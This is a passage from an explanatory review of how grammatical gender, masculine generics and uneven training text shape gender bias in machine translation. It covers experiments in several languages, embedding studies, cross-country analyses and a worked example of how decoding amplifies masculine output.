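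### Reaching the general meaning

Gygax and Gabriel, whose work the 2021 review also covers, asked French speakers more directly whether a sister or a brother could belong to a group of *musiciens*, "musicians". Participants said yes to 95% of the male relatives and 59% of the female ones. When the experiment also included feminine nouns, the figure for female relatives fell to 48%. The feminine forms probably reminded participants that French has a separate way to refer to women, which made the masculine look more like a word for men.

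In a later version, the researchers reminded participants halfway through that the masculine can include women. Acceptance of female relatives rose from 58% to 95%, but participants still took longer to respond to them than to male relatives. In a further experiment, the researchers gave no reminder but included more female relatives than male ones. Participants sped up until they accepted female relatives almost as fast as male ones. French speakers evidently know the rule, but they apply it more easily with a reminder or some practice.

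Gygax and colleagues attribute the male reading of masculine generics to how often people encounter each meaning. Children learn that the masculine refers to boys and men before they learn that it can also refer to mixed groups. Adults keep hearing it used for particular men, as when someone points at a male surgeon and says *le chirurgien*. Haspelmath similarly explains how "America" narrowed to mean the United States.

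### Brain responses and reading times

Judging whether a sentence is sensible takes conscious thought, and participants' answers may not reflect how they normally read. Some researchers therefore record the brain's electrical activity during reading. Mikić Ljubi, Matkovič and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of grammatical gender on the processing of occupational role names*, explain that a mismatch between a noun and a later word for the same people triggers two characteristic responses, the N400 and the P600.

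*The male bias of a generically-intended masculine pronoun* (Redl, Frank and colleagues, 2021) cites a German experiment in which participants read that the students, *die Studenten*, went to the canteen because some of the women, or in another version some of the men, were hungry. A stronger brain response to "women" than to "men" indicates that readers had expected men. Redl and colleagues count this experiment among those that found a male bias, along with studies of eye movements and reading times.

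They also point out that stereotypes changed the size of the bias in German studies of reading times and eye movements, but had made no difference when participants judged sentences. The claim that German readers ignore stereotypes when they see a masculine noun may therefore hold only when they are judging sentences.

The Dutch results are weaker. Redl, Eerland and Sanders tracked readers' eye movements in *The processing of the Dutch masculine generic zijn ‘his’ across stereotype contexts*. The readers saw *Iedereen was zijn veters aan het strikken*, "Everyone was tying his shoelaces", followed by a sentence about Maaike, a woman, or Stefan, a man. If "his" had made them expect men, they should have looked longer at "Maaike", but they did not. They did look longer at a man's name when the activity was stereotypically female.

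In 2021 Redl and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 120 participants and better-matched activities. This time they found a male bias, but only in male participants and only for neutral activities such as tying shoelaces. When they gave the same sentences to another 80 people to judge, they found no bias.

Dutch *zijn* might be closer to neutral than French *voisins* for at least two reasons. The Dutch sentences began with "everyone", which already includes women. Dutch speakers also use masculine pronouns for many objects, such as bicycles, so these pronouns are less closely tied to men. Neither reason applies to Dutch nouns for people, and Redl and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that these nouns still carry a male bias.

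The case for treating English "he" as neutral is weaker. Most of the experiments on it asked people to write a story or describe what they pictured after reading a sentence with generic "he", and nearly all found a male bias. Henley and Abueg reviewed 19 English studies, mostly of pronouns, and found that women consistently interpreted the masculine more generically than men did. Stumm reports that Miller and James repeated a 1979 experiment on "he" thirty years later and found about as strong a bias. A system that translates the Finnish *hän* as "he" is therefore likely to make readers think of a man.

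### Naming celebrities under different wordings

Other experiments test who comes to mind when people supply names. In 2001 Stahlberg, Sczesny and Braun asked 90 German speakers to list three celebrities each from sport, politics, television and music. The participants thought the study was testing their knowledge of the media, but the researchers were counting how many women they named. Some saw the masculine form, such as *Politiker*. Others saw a pair, *Politikerinnen und Politiker*, or a spelling with a capital I in the middle, *PolitikerInnen*, which is meant to cover both women and men.

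Participants named more women with the pair form and the capital-I form than with the masculine form. The difference was 0.59 standard deviations, but with only 30 people in the masculine group, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.14 to 1.04.

Brohmer, Hofer and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment in twelve laboratories for *Effects of the Generic Masculine and Its Alternatives in Germanophone Countries*. Two of the original researchers were on the team. Across the original four categories, participants named an average of 2.5 women out of twelve people after the masculine form, 3.6 after the paired form and 5.5 after the capital-I form. The overall difference was 0.84 standard deviations, larger than in 2001.

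The team also extended the experiment to writers and actors and added two wordings. One was the gender star, which puts an asterisk before the feminine ending and is meant to include people who are neither women nor men. The other avoided gendered nouns, for example by asking for persons in the domain of politics. The extended comparison used answers from 2,697 people.

| Wording | Women named, relative to the masculine |
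|---|---|
| Masculine | 1.0 |
| No gendered noun | 1.2 |
| Feminine and masculine pair | 1.4 |
| Gender star | 1.6 |
| Capital I | 2.0 |

The wording without a gendered noun is the most informative comparison because it shows whom people name when the grammar doesn't indicate gender, and they still named mostly men. Compared with that wording, the masculine reduced the number of women named by about a sixth, while the pair form, the gender star and the capital I increased it. Much of the gap between the masculine and its alternatives therefore comes from the alternatives prompting people to think of women.

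The masculine also seems to have strongly affected a minority of participants. Of those who saw it, 12% named no women, and most people who named only men said they had understood the instruction as asking for men. With the capital I, 8% named only women. *PolitikerInnen* differs from the feminine *Politikerinnen* by a single capital letter, which would explain why some participants thought they were being asked for women.

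When Brohmer and colleagues excluded the 127 people who had named only one sex and said they had read the instruction that way, the masculine no longer differed significantly from the wording without a gendered noun. The pair, the star and the capital I still led people to name more women than either. The loss of a significant difference suggests that the masculine had differed from neutral wording largely because some people took it literally, not because everybody's thinking shifted slightly. It doesn't show that the masculine is neutral, because reading it as "men only" is the failure the experiment was meant to detect.

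Stereotypes about fame explain part of the results. Participants rated how visible women and men were in each field, and on average they rated men as more visible in every field except singing, which they rated about even. People who thought women were more visible in a field named more women. The wording still had an effect after the team accounted for these ratings.

A smaller German replication, *Ladies First or Ladies Last*, tested 344 people on six occupational categories and found differences of 0.71 to 1.12 standard deviations. The male bias tended to be stronger towards the end of participants' lists, possibly because participants thought of a very famous woman first and then continued with men.

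### Singular and plural

Most of these experiments used plurals, but translators often have to translate singular nouns. Bröder and Rosar (2025), in *Welche Geschlechtsvorstellungen erzeugen nicht-referenzielle (generische) Maskulina?*, compared singular and plural nouns in German. Participants filled in blanks with first names in sentences about no particular person, such as one about a hairdresser who usually doesn't work on Mondays. Grammarians would expect the masculine to be most general in such sentences.

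Participants were more likely to give women's names for plurals and for stereotypically female roles such as *Kindergärtner*, "kindergarten teacher". They mostly gave men's names for stereotypically male roles such as *Programmierer*, "computer programmer", especially in the singular. Men were more likely than women to treat the masculine as exclusively male. Grammar cannot explain some of the variation. Participants treated *Christ*, "Christian", as balanced between women and men but *Jude*, "Jew", and *Muslim* as male, although all three nouns are masculine.

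Readers find it even harder to take the masculine as neutral when a singular noun refers to a particular person. Irmen and Kurovskaja asked German speakers to rate sentences such as *Der Lehrer ist meine Schwester*, "The (masculine) teacher is my sister", and *Die Lehrerin ist mein Bruder*, "The (feminine) teacher is my brother". According to the 2021 review, participants rated both kinds of mismatch as less correct and less usual than sentences with matching genders, but they objected less when the masculine noun was used for a sister.

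This partly supports Haspelmath's judgement that a German speaker cannot call a particular woman an *Arzt*. The masculine sounds wrong for her, though less wrong than the feminine does for a man. Results from plurals therefore probably understate how strongly *der Arzt* suggests a man in a German translation of "The doctor phoned me yesterday".

### Paired forms and new spellings in French

French writers can name both sexes in full or shorten the pair with a raised dot, as in *joggeur·euses*. In *There are more women in joggeur·euses than in joggeurs*, Tibblin, van de Weijer and colleagues (2022) asked 1,018 native speakers to estimate the percentage of women in groups described by 22 nouns without a strong stereotype. They compared the masculine with four gender-fair forms, which are intended to include all genders, and found that the masculine led to lower estimates.

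Gender-fair forms may raise readers' estimates of the share of women without making them more accurate. In *How Fair is Gender-Fair Language?*, participants read a short French text about a professional gathering and estimated how many women and men were there. The researchers compared these estimates with what people generally believe about the share of women in each profession. Two gender-fair forms removed the male bias for neutral professions and reduced it for stereotypically female ones. For stereotypically male professions, they made people imagine more women than they would otherwise expect.

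*Examining the glottal stop as a mark of gender-inclusive language in German* (Körner, Glim and Rummer, 2024) reports that some German alternatives to the masculine generic bring women to mind more readily than men. Such a form is also imperfect for a translation meant to leave the gender of some engineers open, but the writer of a job advertisement may choose it to remind readers that women can be engineers.

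### Objections from sceptics

Several German linguists doubt that the experiments show much about ordinary reading. Worldcrunch's *A Cold German Takedown of Gender Inclusive Language* quotes Gisela Zifonun's view that such tests cannot show whether people generally associate the generic masculine with biological sex. Ewa Trutkowski objects that no study has examined one word across the range of sentences in which people use it. Franz Rainer argues that the male bias is usually small.

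Context can settle what a word means. Redl and colleagues describe an English experiment by Duffy and Keir in which people slowed down when they read that a babysitter "found himself humming", unless an earlier passage had said that the babysitter was a man. That experiment tested a stereotype rather than a masculine noun, but a newspaper article about *étudiants* can also make it clear that some of the students are women. This defence of masculine generics is weakest when a machine translates a text that never states anyone's gender, because the reader may have no other information to correct the first impression.

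The experimental tasks may also draw attention to gender. In the 2008 study, some of the deliberately mismatched sentence pairs described a group of monks and then mentioned the women among them. Participants could have learned from these pairs to be suspicious of any mention of women after a masculine noun. The comparison with English makes it unlikely that the task explains the whole effect in French, but the task could have enlarged it.

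Stumm's second experiment gives this objection some support. It used only stereotypically neutral nouns, and participants read the masculine as referring to both women and men. Stumm considers several possible reasons for the change from the first experiment, including different filler sentences, the lack of stereotyped nouns, more coherent test sentences and a display that showed each sentence piece by piece. If the male bias depends on such details, it is less stable than the 2008 results alone suggest.

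The evidence also differs between languages and periods. Nissen asked Spanish speakers to supply first names after masculine plurals and found that they read the plurals as male in 1995 but as general in 2005. But a later Spanish adaptation of the 2008 experiment found a male bias. In German, Schunack and Binanzer repeated two older studies and found the same trends, though some were no longer statistically significant.

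The size of the bias depends on the comparison. The French sentence experiments of 2008 and 2019 found a large gap between men and women, of 17 to 30 percentage points. In the German naming task, the masculine was only modestly worse than wording without a gendered noun. An early German study found the bias only in supporters of gender-fair language. Brohmer and colleagues found that wording had a similar effect whatever participants' politics or attitudes to such language, though they caution that their sample may have been too small to detect such differences.

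These objections narrow the conclusion but do not overturn it for French and German. In both languages, a masculine noun often brings men to mind more easily than women, even after accounting for job stereotypes. Readers can still understand the noun as referring to people of any gender, and they do so more easily when it is plural or names a role not associated with men. A translator therefore cannot assume that readers will take *enseignant* or *Arzt* to leave the person's gender open.

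### Jobs and attitudes

Jarrett (2008), in *Can grammar be sexist?*, reports that Gygax and colleagues described the bias they found as "discriminatory to women" and pointed to job advertisements written in the masculine plural. But their participants judged sentences about umbrellas and coats. They accepted "one of the women" less often, which is evidence of how they understood a masculine plural noun but doesn't show that they would reject a woman's job application.

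Some experiments have tested how wording affects people's views of jobs. According to Brohmer and colleagues, American women students who read a job advertisement with only male pronouns expected to belong less in the job and felt less motivated to pursue it than those who read inclusive wording. In a study by Vervecken and colleagues, schoolchildren saw the titles of stereotypically male jobs either in the masculine alone or in paired masculine and feminine forms. Those who saw only the masculine thought women less likely to succeed in these jobs, and the girls in that group were less interested in doing the jobs themselves. Both studies recorded what people said soon after reading a text, not which jobs they later applied for or got.

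## Unequal treatment of women and men in vocabulary and texts

French *couturier* and *couturière* are the masculine and feminine forms of one noun, but the first usually means a fashion designer and the second a seamstress. This difference comes from how speakers have used the two words, not from a rule of agreement. Women and men are also treated unequally in how often writers specify a person's gender and in whose words appear in the texts used to train translation systems. These inequalities exist even in languages without grammatical gender, so grammar cannot be their only cause, though some researchers argue that it contributes.

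### Feminine words with less prestige

In 1975 Muriel Schulz called this pattern "semantic derogation", meaning that a feminine word comes to stand for something less respected than its masculine counterpart. Savoldi and colleagues, who cite Schulz in their 2021 review, also give the English example of "major", someone who commands soldiers, and "majorette", someone who marches in a parade. *The Gendering of Language* (Prewitt-Freilino, Caswell and Laakso, 2011) compares the *Oxford English Dictionary* entries for "steward" and "stewardess". The main sense of "steward" is an official who runs a household and supervises its servants, whereas a stewardess may just look after airline passengers. This comparison overstates the difference, because a man who serves airline passengers is also called a steward.

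Such pairs limit a translator's choices. Calling the woman who runs a fashion house a *couturière* may suggest that she does the sewing, so a translator might use the masculine to keep her rank. *Identifying Gender Stereotypes and Biases in Automated Translation from English to Italian* (Mohammadi, Tamborini et al., 2025) reports that Italian speakers coined feminine titles such as *avvocata* (lawyer) and *ingegnera* (engineer) as more women entered public life, and that part of the public is still reluctant to use them. A masculine title for a woman can therefore result from the connotations or limited acceptance of the feminine word, as well as from the grammatical default.

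Critics of sexist language chose these pairs for their striking differences in meaning, so the examples don't show how common derogation is. Many other pairs, such as *étudiant* and *étudiante*, differ only in gender.

### Specifying that someone is a woman

Writers sometimes specify a woman's gender when neither the grammar nor the context requires it. Romaine searched a collection of English texts and found 155 cases of "female doctor", "woman doctor" or "lady doctor", but only 14 of "male doctor".

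One explanation is that writers mention a person's sex when they think readers won't expect it, as with "male nurse". If most doctors in these texts were men, readers would assume that a doctor was a man unless the writer said otherwise. Romaine's counts may therefore partly reflect an unequal profession, and we can't tell from them whether writers would still single out women if half of all doctors were women.

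Turkish words for children are a better test, because about half of all children are girls, so rarity can't explain why speakers treat them as the special case. According to research by Braun that Savoldi and colleagues cite, Turkish speakers distinguish *çocuk*, "child", from *kız çocuğu*, "girl child". The vocabulary doesn't force them to do this, since they could specify a boy just as easily by adding *erkek*, "male".

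The same assumption can affect a word with no gender marking. Danish *dommer*, "judge", applies equally to women and men, but Danish speakers tend to use *han*, "he", when they refer to judges in general.

### Whose words the texts contain

Europarl is a collection of European Parliament debates and their translations that researchers have often used to build translation systems. Women spoke only about 30% of its sentences. Savoldi and colleagues attribute this to the barriers that have kept women out of parliamentary seats. The figure alone doesn't show that women spoke less than men once elected, which would require comparing it with women's share of the seats.

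The imbalance between male and female speakers has a direct grammatical effect in some languages. In French, a man says *je suis convaincu* ("I am convinced"), while a woman says *je suis convaincue*. A collection with more male speakers will usually contain more masculine forms of this kind, even if every speaker uses French correctly and none of them says anything about women.

How often texts mention women is a separate matter from how much women speak. *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men* (Bailey, Williams and Cimpian, 2022) cites earlier counts in which "he" was more common than "she" in news coverage and published books. Some of those uses were generic, so the counts don't measure how many men the texts were about. In the paper's own, much larger collection of web pages, words for men were not significantly more frequent than words for women.

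### Measuring associations with word embeddings

Texts can mention women and men equally often and still describe them differently. Researchers look for such differences with word embeddings, which represent each word as a point in a space of several hundred dimensions. A program positions the points by tracking which words occur near which others in a large amount of text, so words that appear in similar surroundings end up close together. Bailey and colleagues explain the principle with an invented word. Someone who reads that Joe boiled water for tea in a "balak" can guess that it is a sort of kettle, because "kettle" often appears near the same words.

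The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two words' positions. It is 1 for words with identical patterns of use and around 0 for words with unrelated patterns. In the embedding that Bailey and colleagues used, "scientist" scored 0.767 with "researcher", 0.204 with "smart" and 0.036 with "instead".

Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, used this measure to find out whether ordinary text associates men with careers and women with family. They took an existing embedding based on 840 billion words from the web and gave each of eight men's names and eight women's names a score:

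*score of a name = average similarity to career words − average similarity to family words*

They then subtracted the average score of the women's names from that of the men's names and divided the difference by the standard deviation of all sixteen scores. The result was 1.81, out of a possible maximum of 2. They also replaced the names with words such as "he", "she", "brother" and "sister". Compared with female words, male words were closer to mathematics than to the arts (1.06) and closer to science than to the arts (1.24). The team published the study in 2017 under the milder title *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*.

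Some of these associations match employment data. For 50 occupations, the researchers compared each job title's closeness to female words with the percentage of women in that job in the United States in 2015. The correlation was 0.90, so the embedding ranked jobs by their share of women quite accurately. But a correlation measures only how well two sets of numbers rise and fall together, so it doesn't show whether a job with equal numbers of women and men lies halfway between the male and female words.

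Embeddings also reflect beliefs about jobs. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker* (2016), the positions of job titles between "she" and "he" correlated at 0.51 with people's ratings of how stereotypical the jobs were. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017) compares an embedding with both such ratings and actual employment, and finds that the embedding matched the ratings more closely. A system that learned from these texts would therefore learn partly from stereotypes, not only from the actual shares of women and men in each job.

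Bailey and colleagues studied a more general association, between words for people and words for men. They compared 30 words for people in general, such as "person", "someone" and "humanity", with 36 words for men and 38 for women, using an embedding trained on more than 630 billion words of web text, mostly in English. The words for people were closer to the words for men than to the words for women by 0.465 standard deviations, a medium-sized difference that is much smaller than the one for science and the arts.

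The result remained when the researchers removed words such as "he" that can serve as masculine generics. Words for women and men had similar overall frequencies, so the cause was probably not just more writing about men. Adding more sentences about women to such a collection might therefore not remove the association if writers kept using "person" and "man" in similar ways.

Words for women were also closer to traits that people consider typical of women, such as "compassionate", than to traits considered typical of men, such as "brave", while words for men were about equally close to both. This fits Romaine's finding about doctors, since in both cases the texts present a man as the typical person and a woman as a particular kind of person.

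Semantic derogation may lower the standing of particular feminine words, but this does not mean that texts describe women more negatively than men overall. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) reports no clear difference between women's and men's names in how close they are to words for positive and negative emotions.

### Comparing 25 languages

Most of this evidence comes from English. Lewis and Lupyan (2020) extended the method to 25 languages and compared the texts with speakers' results on an online test, which more than 650,000 people in 39 countries had taken. The test measures how much faster people sort words when "male" shares a key with "career" and "female" with "family" than when the pairs are swapped. A larger difference in speed suggests a stronger mental association between men and careers.

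In languages whose texts associated men more strongly with careers, speakers' reaction times tended to show a stronger association too. The correlation was 0.48 for embeddings built from Wikipedia and 0.50 for those built from film and television subtitles. These estimates are imprecise because they are based on so few languages, and the true value for Wikipedia could plausibly be between 0.11 and 0.74. The correlation disappeared when the researchers used the associations people openly stated instead of their reaction times.

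These results could arise because people learn stereotypes from language, because they put existing stereotypes into their writing, or because some third factor affects both language and stereotypes. In a Carnegie Mellon University press release, Lupyan said the findings suggest a causal influence of language, while Lewis stressed the need for experiments and for studies that follow changes over time.

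Lewis and Lupyan also checked whether grammatical gender was related to how strongly speakers associated men with careers. Speakers of the 12 languages with grammatical gender did not differ reliably from speakers of the other 13. However, the association was stronger in languages where a larger share of job titles had separate forms for women and men, such as "waiter" and "waitress" (a correlation of 0.57). A language can have grammatical gender and still use a single form for many job titles, as French does with *juge*, "judge".

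Lewis and Lupyan think this result is hard to explain if language only reflects existing stereotypes, because the structure of a language changes slowly. This argument works well for agreement rules but less well for job titles, which can change within a generation, as Italian *ingegnera* shows. A society that divides work sharply between women and men may have more use for separate titles.

This finding need not conflict with the German experiments in which paired titles led people to name more women. Those experiments measured who came to mind just after people had read a pair. Lewis and Lupyan measured associations that people had built up over years, during which speakers of a language with two titles may have mostly used one of them.

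Another study, described in The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, did find more prejudice in the word associations of languages with grammatical gender than in those of genderless ones. Male words were more closely associated than female words with qualities such as competence and confidence, but only in the gendered languages. The study tested how favourably texts treat women and men, not whether they link men with careers, so both results could be correct.

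### The claim that gendered grammar produces inequality

The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf suggested that dividing all nouns into masculine and feminine makes other divisions between the sexes seem natural. If he was right, grammar could help cause the inequality that texts record. Prewitt-Freilino and her colleagues tested a version of this idea across 111 countries, using the World Economic Forum's scores for equality between women and men, where 1 means parity.

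They expected countries whose languages have grammatical gender to do worst and those whose languages have notional gender, such as English, to do best. They reasoned that "he or she" mentions women explicitly, while neutral words can still make people think of men. In an earlier experiment, 42% of children who read a prompt with "he or she" wrote a story about a girl, compared with 18% of those who read "they".

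| Score | Grammatical gender (73 countries) | Notional gender (12) | Genderless (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Overall, adjusted | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Economic participation | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Economic participation, adjusted | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.68 |

The adjusted scores account for region, religion, system of government and level of development. Countries whose languages have grammatical gender scored significantly lower overall than countries with genderless languages only after this adjustment. In economic participation, they scored lower with or without it. The groups did not differ significantly in education or health.

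The classification of some countries is doubtful. The researchers put Iceland in the notional group and Lithuania in the genderless one, although Icelandic and Lithuanian both have grammatical gender. They put South Korea among the countries with grammatical gender, although Korean has none. Correcting these classifications would narrow the gap in scores between the grammatical gender group and the other two, since Iceland and Lithuania scored well and South Korea scored poorly.

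Studies also differ in how they define a gendered language. EPAR, a policy research group at the University of Washington, lists several measures of how gendered a language is, some graded and others binary. Corbett counts English as a gender language, but economists who require nouns for objects to have a gender do not.

### Related languages and neighbouring countries

A more serious problem is that the 111 countries are not independent cases. Spanish is the main language in 18 of the 73 countries with grammatical gender, and 17 of those 18 acquired it through Spanish colonisation, along with Catholicism and much of their law. If women's employment is low in several of these countries, the cause could be anything they inherited together. A statistical test that treats them as independent will make the evidence look stronger than it is.

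Fourteen more of the 73 countries speak mainly Arabic, and their average score for economic participation is only 0.43. Without them, the average for countries with grammatical gender would rise from 0.59 to about 0.63, halving the gap with genderless countries. Arabic grammar may not explain the low scores, because Turkey and Iran, which have genderless languages and share a region and a majority religion with most of these countries, scored 0.40 and 0.38.

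The notional group's average also depends heavily on one region. Denmark, Iceland, Norway and Sweden scored between 0.76 and 0.83 overall. The other eight countries in the group averaged about 0.70, the same as the adjusted average for genderless countries.

In *Gendered Language*, Jakiela and Ozier (2022) classified 4,346 languages, which cover over 99% of the world's population, and estimated the share of each country's people who speak a language with grammatical gender. They found that such languages are associated with women's labour force participation that is 9 percentage points lower, and with a gap between men's and women's participation that is 10 points larger.

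To account for shared ancestry, the researchers grouped related languages into clusters (203 in the 2020 version of the paper) whose members all have grammatical gender or all lack it. They then used a computer to assign grammatical gender to whole clusters at random, thousands of times, and recalculated the association each time. Because related languages always changed together, a large family could not count as dozens of separate pieces of evidence. Random assignment rarely produced an association as strong as the real one, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

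A shared cause is harder to exclude. Jakiela and Ozier adjusted for three old ways of life that predict whether a people's language has grammatical gender: ploughing, keeping horses or camels, and milking animals. The association remained after these adjustments. A World Bank blog post, *grammar holding back efficiency and growth*, reports their estimate of how strong unmeasured influences would have to be to explain it away. For women's participation in the labour force, these influences would need to be 1.44 times as closely related to grammatical gender as the measured ones, and for the gap between women and men, 3.23 times. The first figure is not high, given how difficult it is to measure the history of family law or religious custom in every country.

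They also compared people within countries, which removes differences in national law. In India, and in a group of four African countries (Kenya, Niger, Nigeria and Uganda), women whose native language has grammatical gender had less education and were less likely to be in the labour force than other women. These gaps remained after they adjusted for religion. But language groups within a country often differ in other ways. In Nigeria, Hausa has grammatical gender and Yoruba does not, but Hausa speakers live mainly in the poorer north and Yoruba speakers in the richer south-west.

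Jakiela and Ozier accept that some unrecorded cultural trait could have produced both the grammar and the inequality. They consider this less likely because many linguists see no meaningful connection between a language's structure and its speakers' culture. But they do not address the possibility that a people can pass on a grammar and a set of customs to its descendants, or impose both on those it conquers, without either having caused the other.

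Experiments avoid part of this problem. Pérez and Tavits, whose work Jakiela and Ozier cite, interviewed bilingual speakers of Estonian and Russian in a randomly chosen one of the two languages. Those who answered in Russian, which has grammatical gender, supported equality between women and men less than those who answered in genderless Estonian. Because the choice was random, the difference shows that the interview language affected the answers. It doesn't show that grammar was responsible, since speaking Russian may also remind people of attitudes they met in Russian-speaking families, schools and media.

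Together, these studies show that grammatical gender and women's disadvantage often occur in the same places, but not that the grammar causes the disadvantage. The evidence is stronger for employment than for equality overall.

### Finnish, Turkish and Basque

Finland and Turkey both have genderless languages, but in the data of Prewitt-Freilino and her colleagues, Finland's overall score for gender equality was 0.83, tied with Iceland for the highest, while Turkey's was 0.58, near the bottom. A genderless language is evidently not enough to make women and men equal. Comparing two countries cannot rule out a small average effect of language type, but the gap between Finland and Turkey is far larger than any gap between the averages for the three types of language.

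The history of Persian supports the same conclusion. The language once had grammatical gender, and linguists attribute its loss to the merging of word endings. Iran, where most people speak Persian, had the same overall score as Turkey.

Vocabulary can be unequal even in languages without grammatical gender, such as Finnish and Javanese. The Finnish word for a lawyer of either sex is *lakimies*, literally "lawman", which presents a man as the typical lawyer. In Javanese, a husband addresses his wife as *dik*, "younger sibling", and she calls him *mas*, "older brother", whatever their ages, so the words express rank.

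Basque is harder to use as a test of how grammar affects society. Most of its roughly 750,000 speakers live in a territory divided between Spain and France, so they share laws, employers and media with speakers of Spanish and French, which both have grammatical gender. If women in the Basque Country hold fewer of the best-paid jobs, that is weak evidence about the effects of the Basque language.

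Basque texts could associate a job with men through the words around it. Murillo and colleagues point out that Basque has gendered words for some relatives, such as "aunt" and "grandfather", and that its personal names usually indicate gender, with Aitor typically a man and Ane a woman. The word for an engineer, *ingeniari*, is the same for everyone. But if newspapers write about more engineers called Aitor than Ane, *ingeniari* will tend to appear in the same contexts as men's names, and a program trained on those newspapers can associate engineers with men.

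## How translation systems turn uneven text into masculine output

If a translation system's training texts use the masculine for 60% of engineers, the system could in principle use it for 60% of the engineers whose gender the source text doesn't specify, reproducing the imbalance without adding to it. But several steps in building and running the system can raise that share, and researchers have tested some of them separately.

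In 1996 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum divided bias in computer systems into three kinds by origin. Savoldi and colleagues applied these to translation in a 2021 review. Pre-existing bias comes from society, as when a system learns from the debates of a parliament with few women. Technical bias comes from decisions about data, design, training and testing. Emergent bias appears when people use a system in circumstances its developers didn't design it for.

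The review treats the three kinds of bias as points on a continuum, and some cases do fall between them. For example, a developer who trains a system on parliamentary debates makes a technical decision that brings in a pre-existing bias. Masculine generics are also hard to classify. They are already in the texts that developers use, but they make a text more masculine even where women and men are equal in number.

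### A worked example

A small calculation with invented figures can separate the effects of society, convention and the system. Let *m* be the share of men in an occupation. Let *g* be the share of mentions that are generic and therefore in the masculine. The other mentions are about particular people, and we can assume that they divide between men and women as the occupation does. The masculine share of the text is then:

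*m*(1 − *g*) + *g*

Suppose that half the people in the occupation are men (*m* = 0.5) and that a fifth of the mentions are generic (*g* = 0.2). The masculine share of mentions is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.2 = 0.6, or 60%, even though writers mention individual women as often as individual men.

A system that learns from this text and always picks the more likely form will use the masculine 100% of the time when the source is ambiguous. The masculine share of its output is then 50 percentage points above the real share of men. The convention accounts for 10 of those points and the system's rule for the other 40. Those 40 points are amplification, which means that the output is more uneven than the text the system learned from.

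The masculine wins whenever it makes up more than half of the text. Solving *m*(1 − *g*) + *g* > 0.5 for *m* gives:

*m* > (0.5 − *g*) / (1 − *g*)

Without generics, the system would output the masculine only if most workers in the occupation were men. With *g* = 0.2, the threshold falls to 0.3 / 0.8, or 37.5%, so an occupation in which 60% of the workers are women is still translated as masculine. The table keeps *g* at 0.2 and varies the share of men.

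| Men in the occupation | Masculine share of the text | Masculine share of the output |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 92% | 100% |
| 50% | 60% | 100% |
| 40% | 52% | 100% |
| 35% | 48% | 0% |
| 20% | 36% | 0% |

The last row could represent nurses. Convention makes the text more masculine than the occupation, but the rule then makes every nurse feminine. The same rule can therefore produce a masculine doctor and a feminine nurse, which a masculine default alone can't do. The output also reflects social change poorly. It stays the same as the share of men falls from 90% to 40%, then switches entirely from masculine to feminine between 40% and 35%.

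Amplification doesn't have to make the output much more masculine overall. If a text mentions the 50% occupation and the 20% occupation equally often, the text is 48% masculine and the output 50%. The output becomes mostly masculine when most mentions belong to occupations above the threshold, and more generics lower that threshold. With *g* = 0.4 it is about 17%, so the nurses are translated as masculine too. If more than half of all mentions are generic, the output is masculine even for an occupation without any men.

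A fifth may be a low guess for some texts, since masculine generics were common in the Spanish test sentences that Murillo and colleagues examined. Real systems are also less uniform than this one because they compute probabilities from the whole sentence, so they can translate the same occupation as masculine in one sentence and feminine in another. Writers may also mention men more often than men's share of the occupation would suggest, which would further raise the masculine share of the text.

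### What the decoder learns

Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, measured amplification in systems that translate spoken English into written Spanish, French or Italian. An English speaker who says "I have become a student" does not mark gender grammatically, but Italian requires *diventato* for a man and *diventata* for a woman. The researchers chose systems trained on one public collection of talks so they could count how often each form appeared there. On average, masculine forms made up 68% to 71% of the occurrences of the words they studied, depending on the language.

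They then replaced the encoder's output with zeros. The decoder could still use the words it had already written but received nothing from the audio, so its probabilities reflected only what it had learned about the target language. In one system, the masculine had an average probability of 74% to 81%, somewhat more than its share of the training text, so training had amplified it. In a system with a different design, the average was 63% to 64%, less than the masculine's share of the training text, so training had weakened it.

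*Diventato* accounted for 57% of its pair in the first system's training text, but the decoder gave it 85%, so the system hadn't simply stored a separate count for each word. Conti and colleagues conclude that such systems learn a general pattern in which masculine forms are more common, and apply it to individual words. If they are right, an occupation with equal numbers of women and men could be translated with a masculine form because of how writers refer to people in other occupations.

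A clear signal can outweigh this pattern. When the woman's voice was restored in the same example, the system gave *diventata* a probability of 99%. Of the 197 feminine words it wrote in Spanish, 173 were rarer in the training text than their masculine forms.

Mohammadi and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that the bias comes mainly from word embeddings and that translation adds little. They gave Google Translate 157 English words that don't specify gender, and the Italian output was masculine for 91 and feminine for 32. But they based their conclusion on finding that, when they compared embeddings before and after translation, the words had moved closer to both masculine and feminine terms.

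Their comparison doesn't rule out amplification, because the distance between words in an embedding doesn't measure how often a system chooses the masculine. The 91 masculine words are also weak evidence of bias. Italian dictionaries list adjectives and many job titles under the masculine, so a person translating a list of isolated words would probably write mostly masculine forms too.

### Searching for the likeliest translation

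A translation system can turn its word probabilities into a sentence in several ways. Sampling draws each word at random in proportion to its probability. Greedy search takes the most probable word at each step. Beam search, long the usual method in neural translation, keeps several promising partial translations, extends them, and picks the finished one with the highest overall probability.

Both kinds of search resemble the rule in the worked example, and developers have a good reason to use them. Suppose they judge a system by how often it matches a human translator, and the translator writes the masculine in 60% of cases. A system that always writes the masculine will match 60% of the time. One that writes it at random in 60% of cases will match only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), so it scores lower even though its output is less uneven.

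Roberts, Liang and colleagues (2020) found in *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation* that a fully trained system scored 14 BLEU points higher with search than with sampling, a large gain. BLEU measures how many short sequences of words a translation shares with a human one.

To measure the effect on pronouns, they compared the two methods at equal quality, translating from German into English. The system produced 35% of the instances of "she" in the human translations with sampling but 4% with beam search. For "her", the figures were 33% and 2%. Beam search also replaced "she" and "her" with masculine pronouns more often than sampling did, and never replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones.

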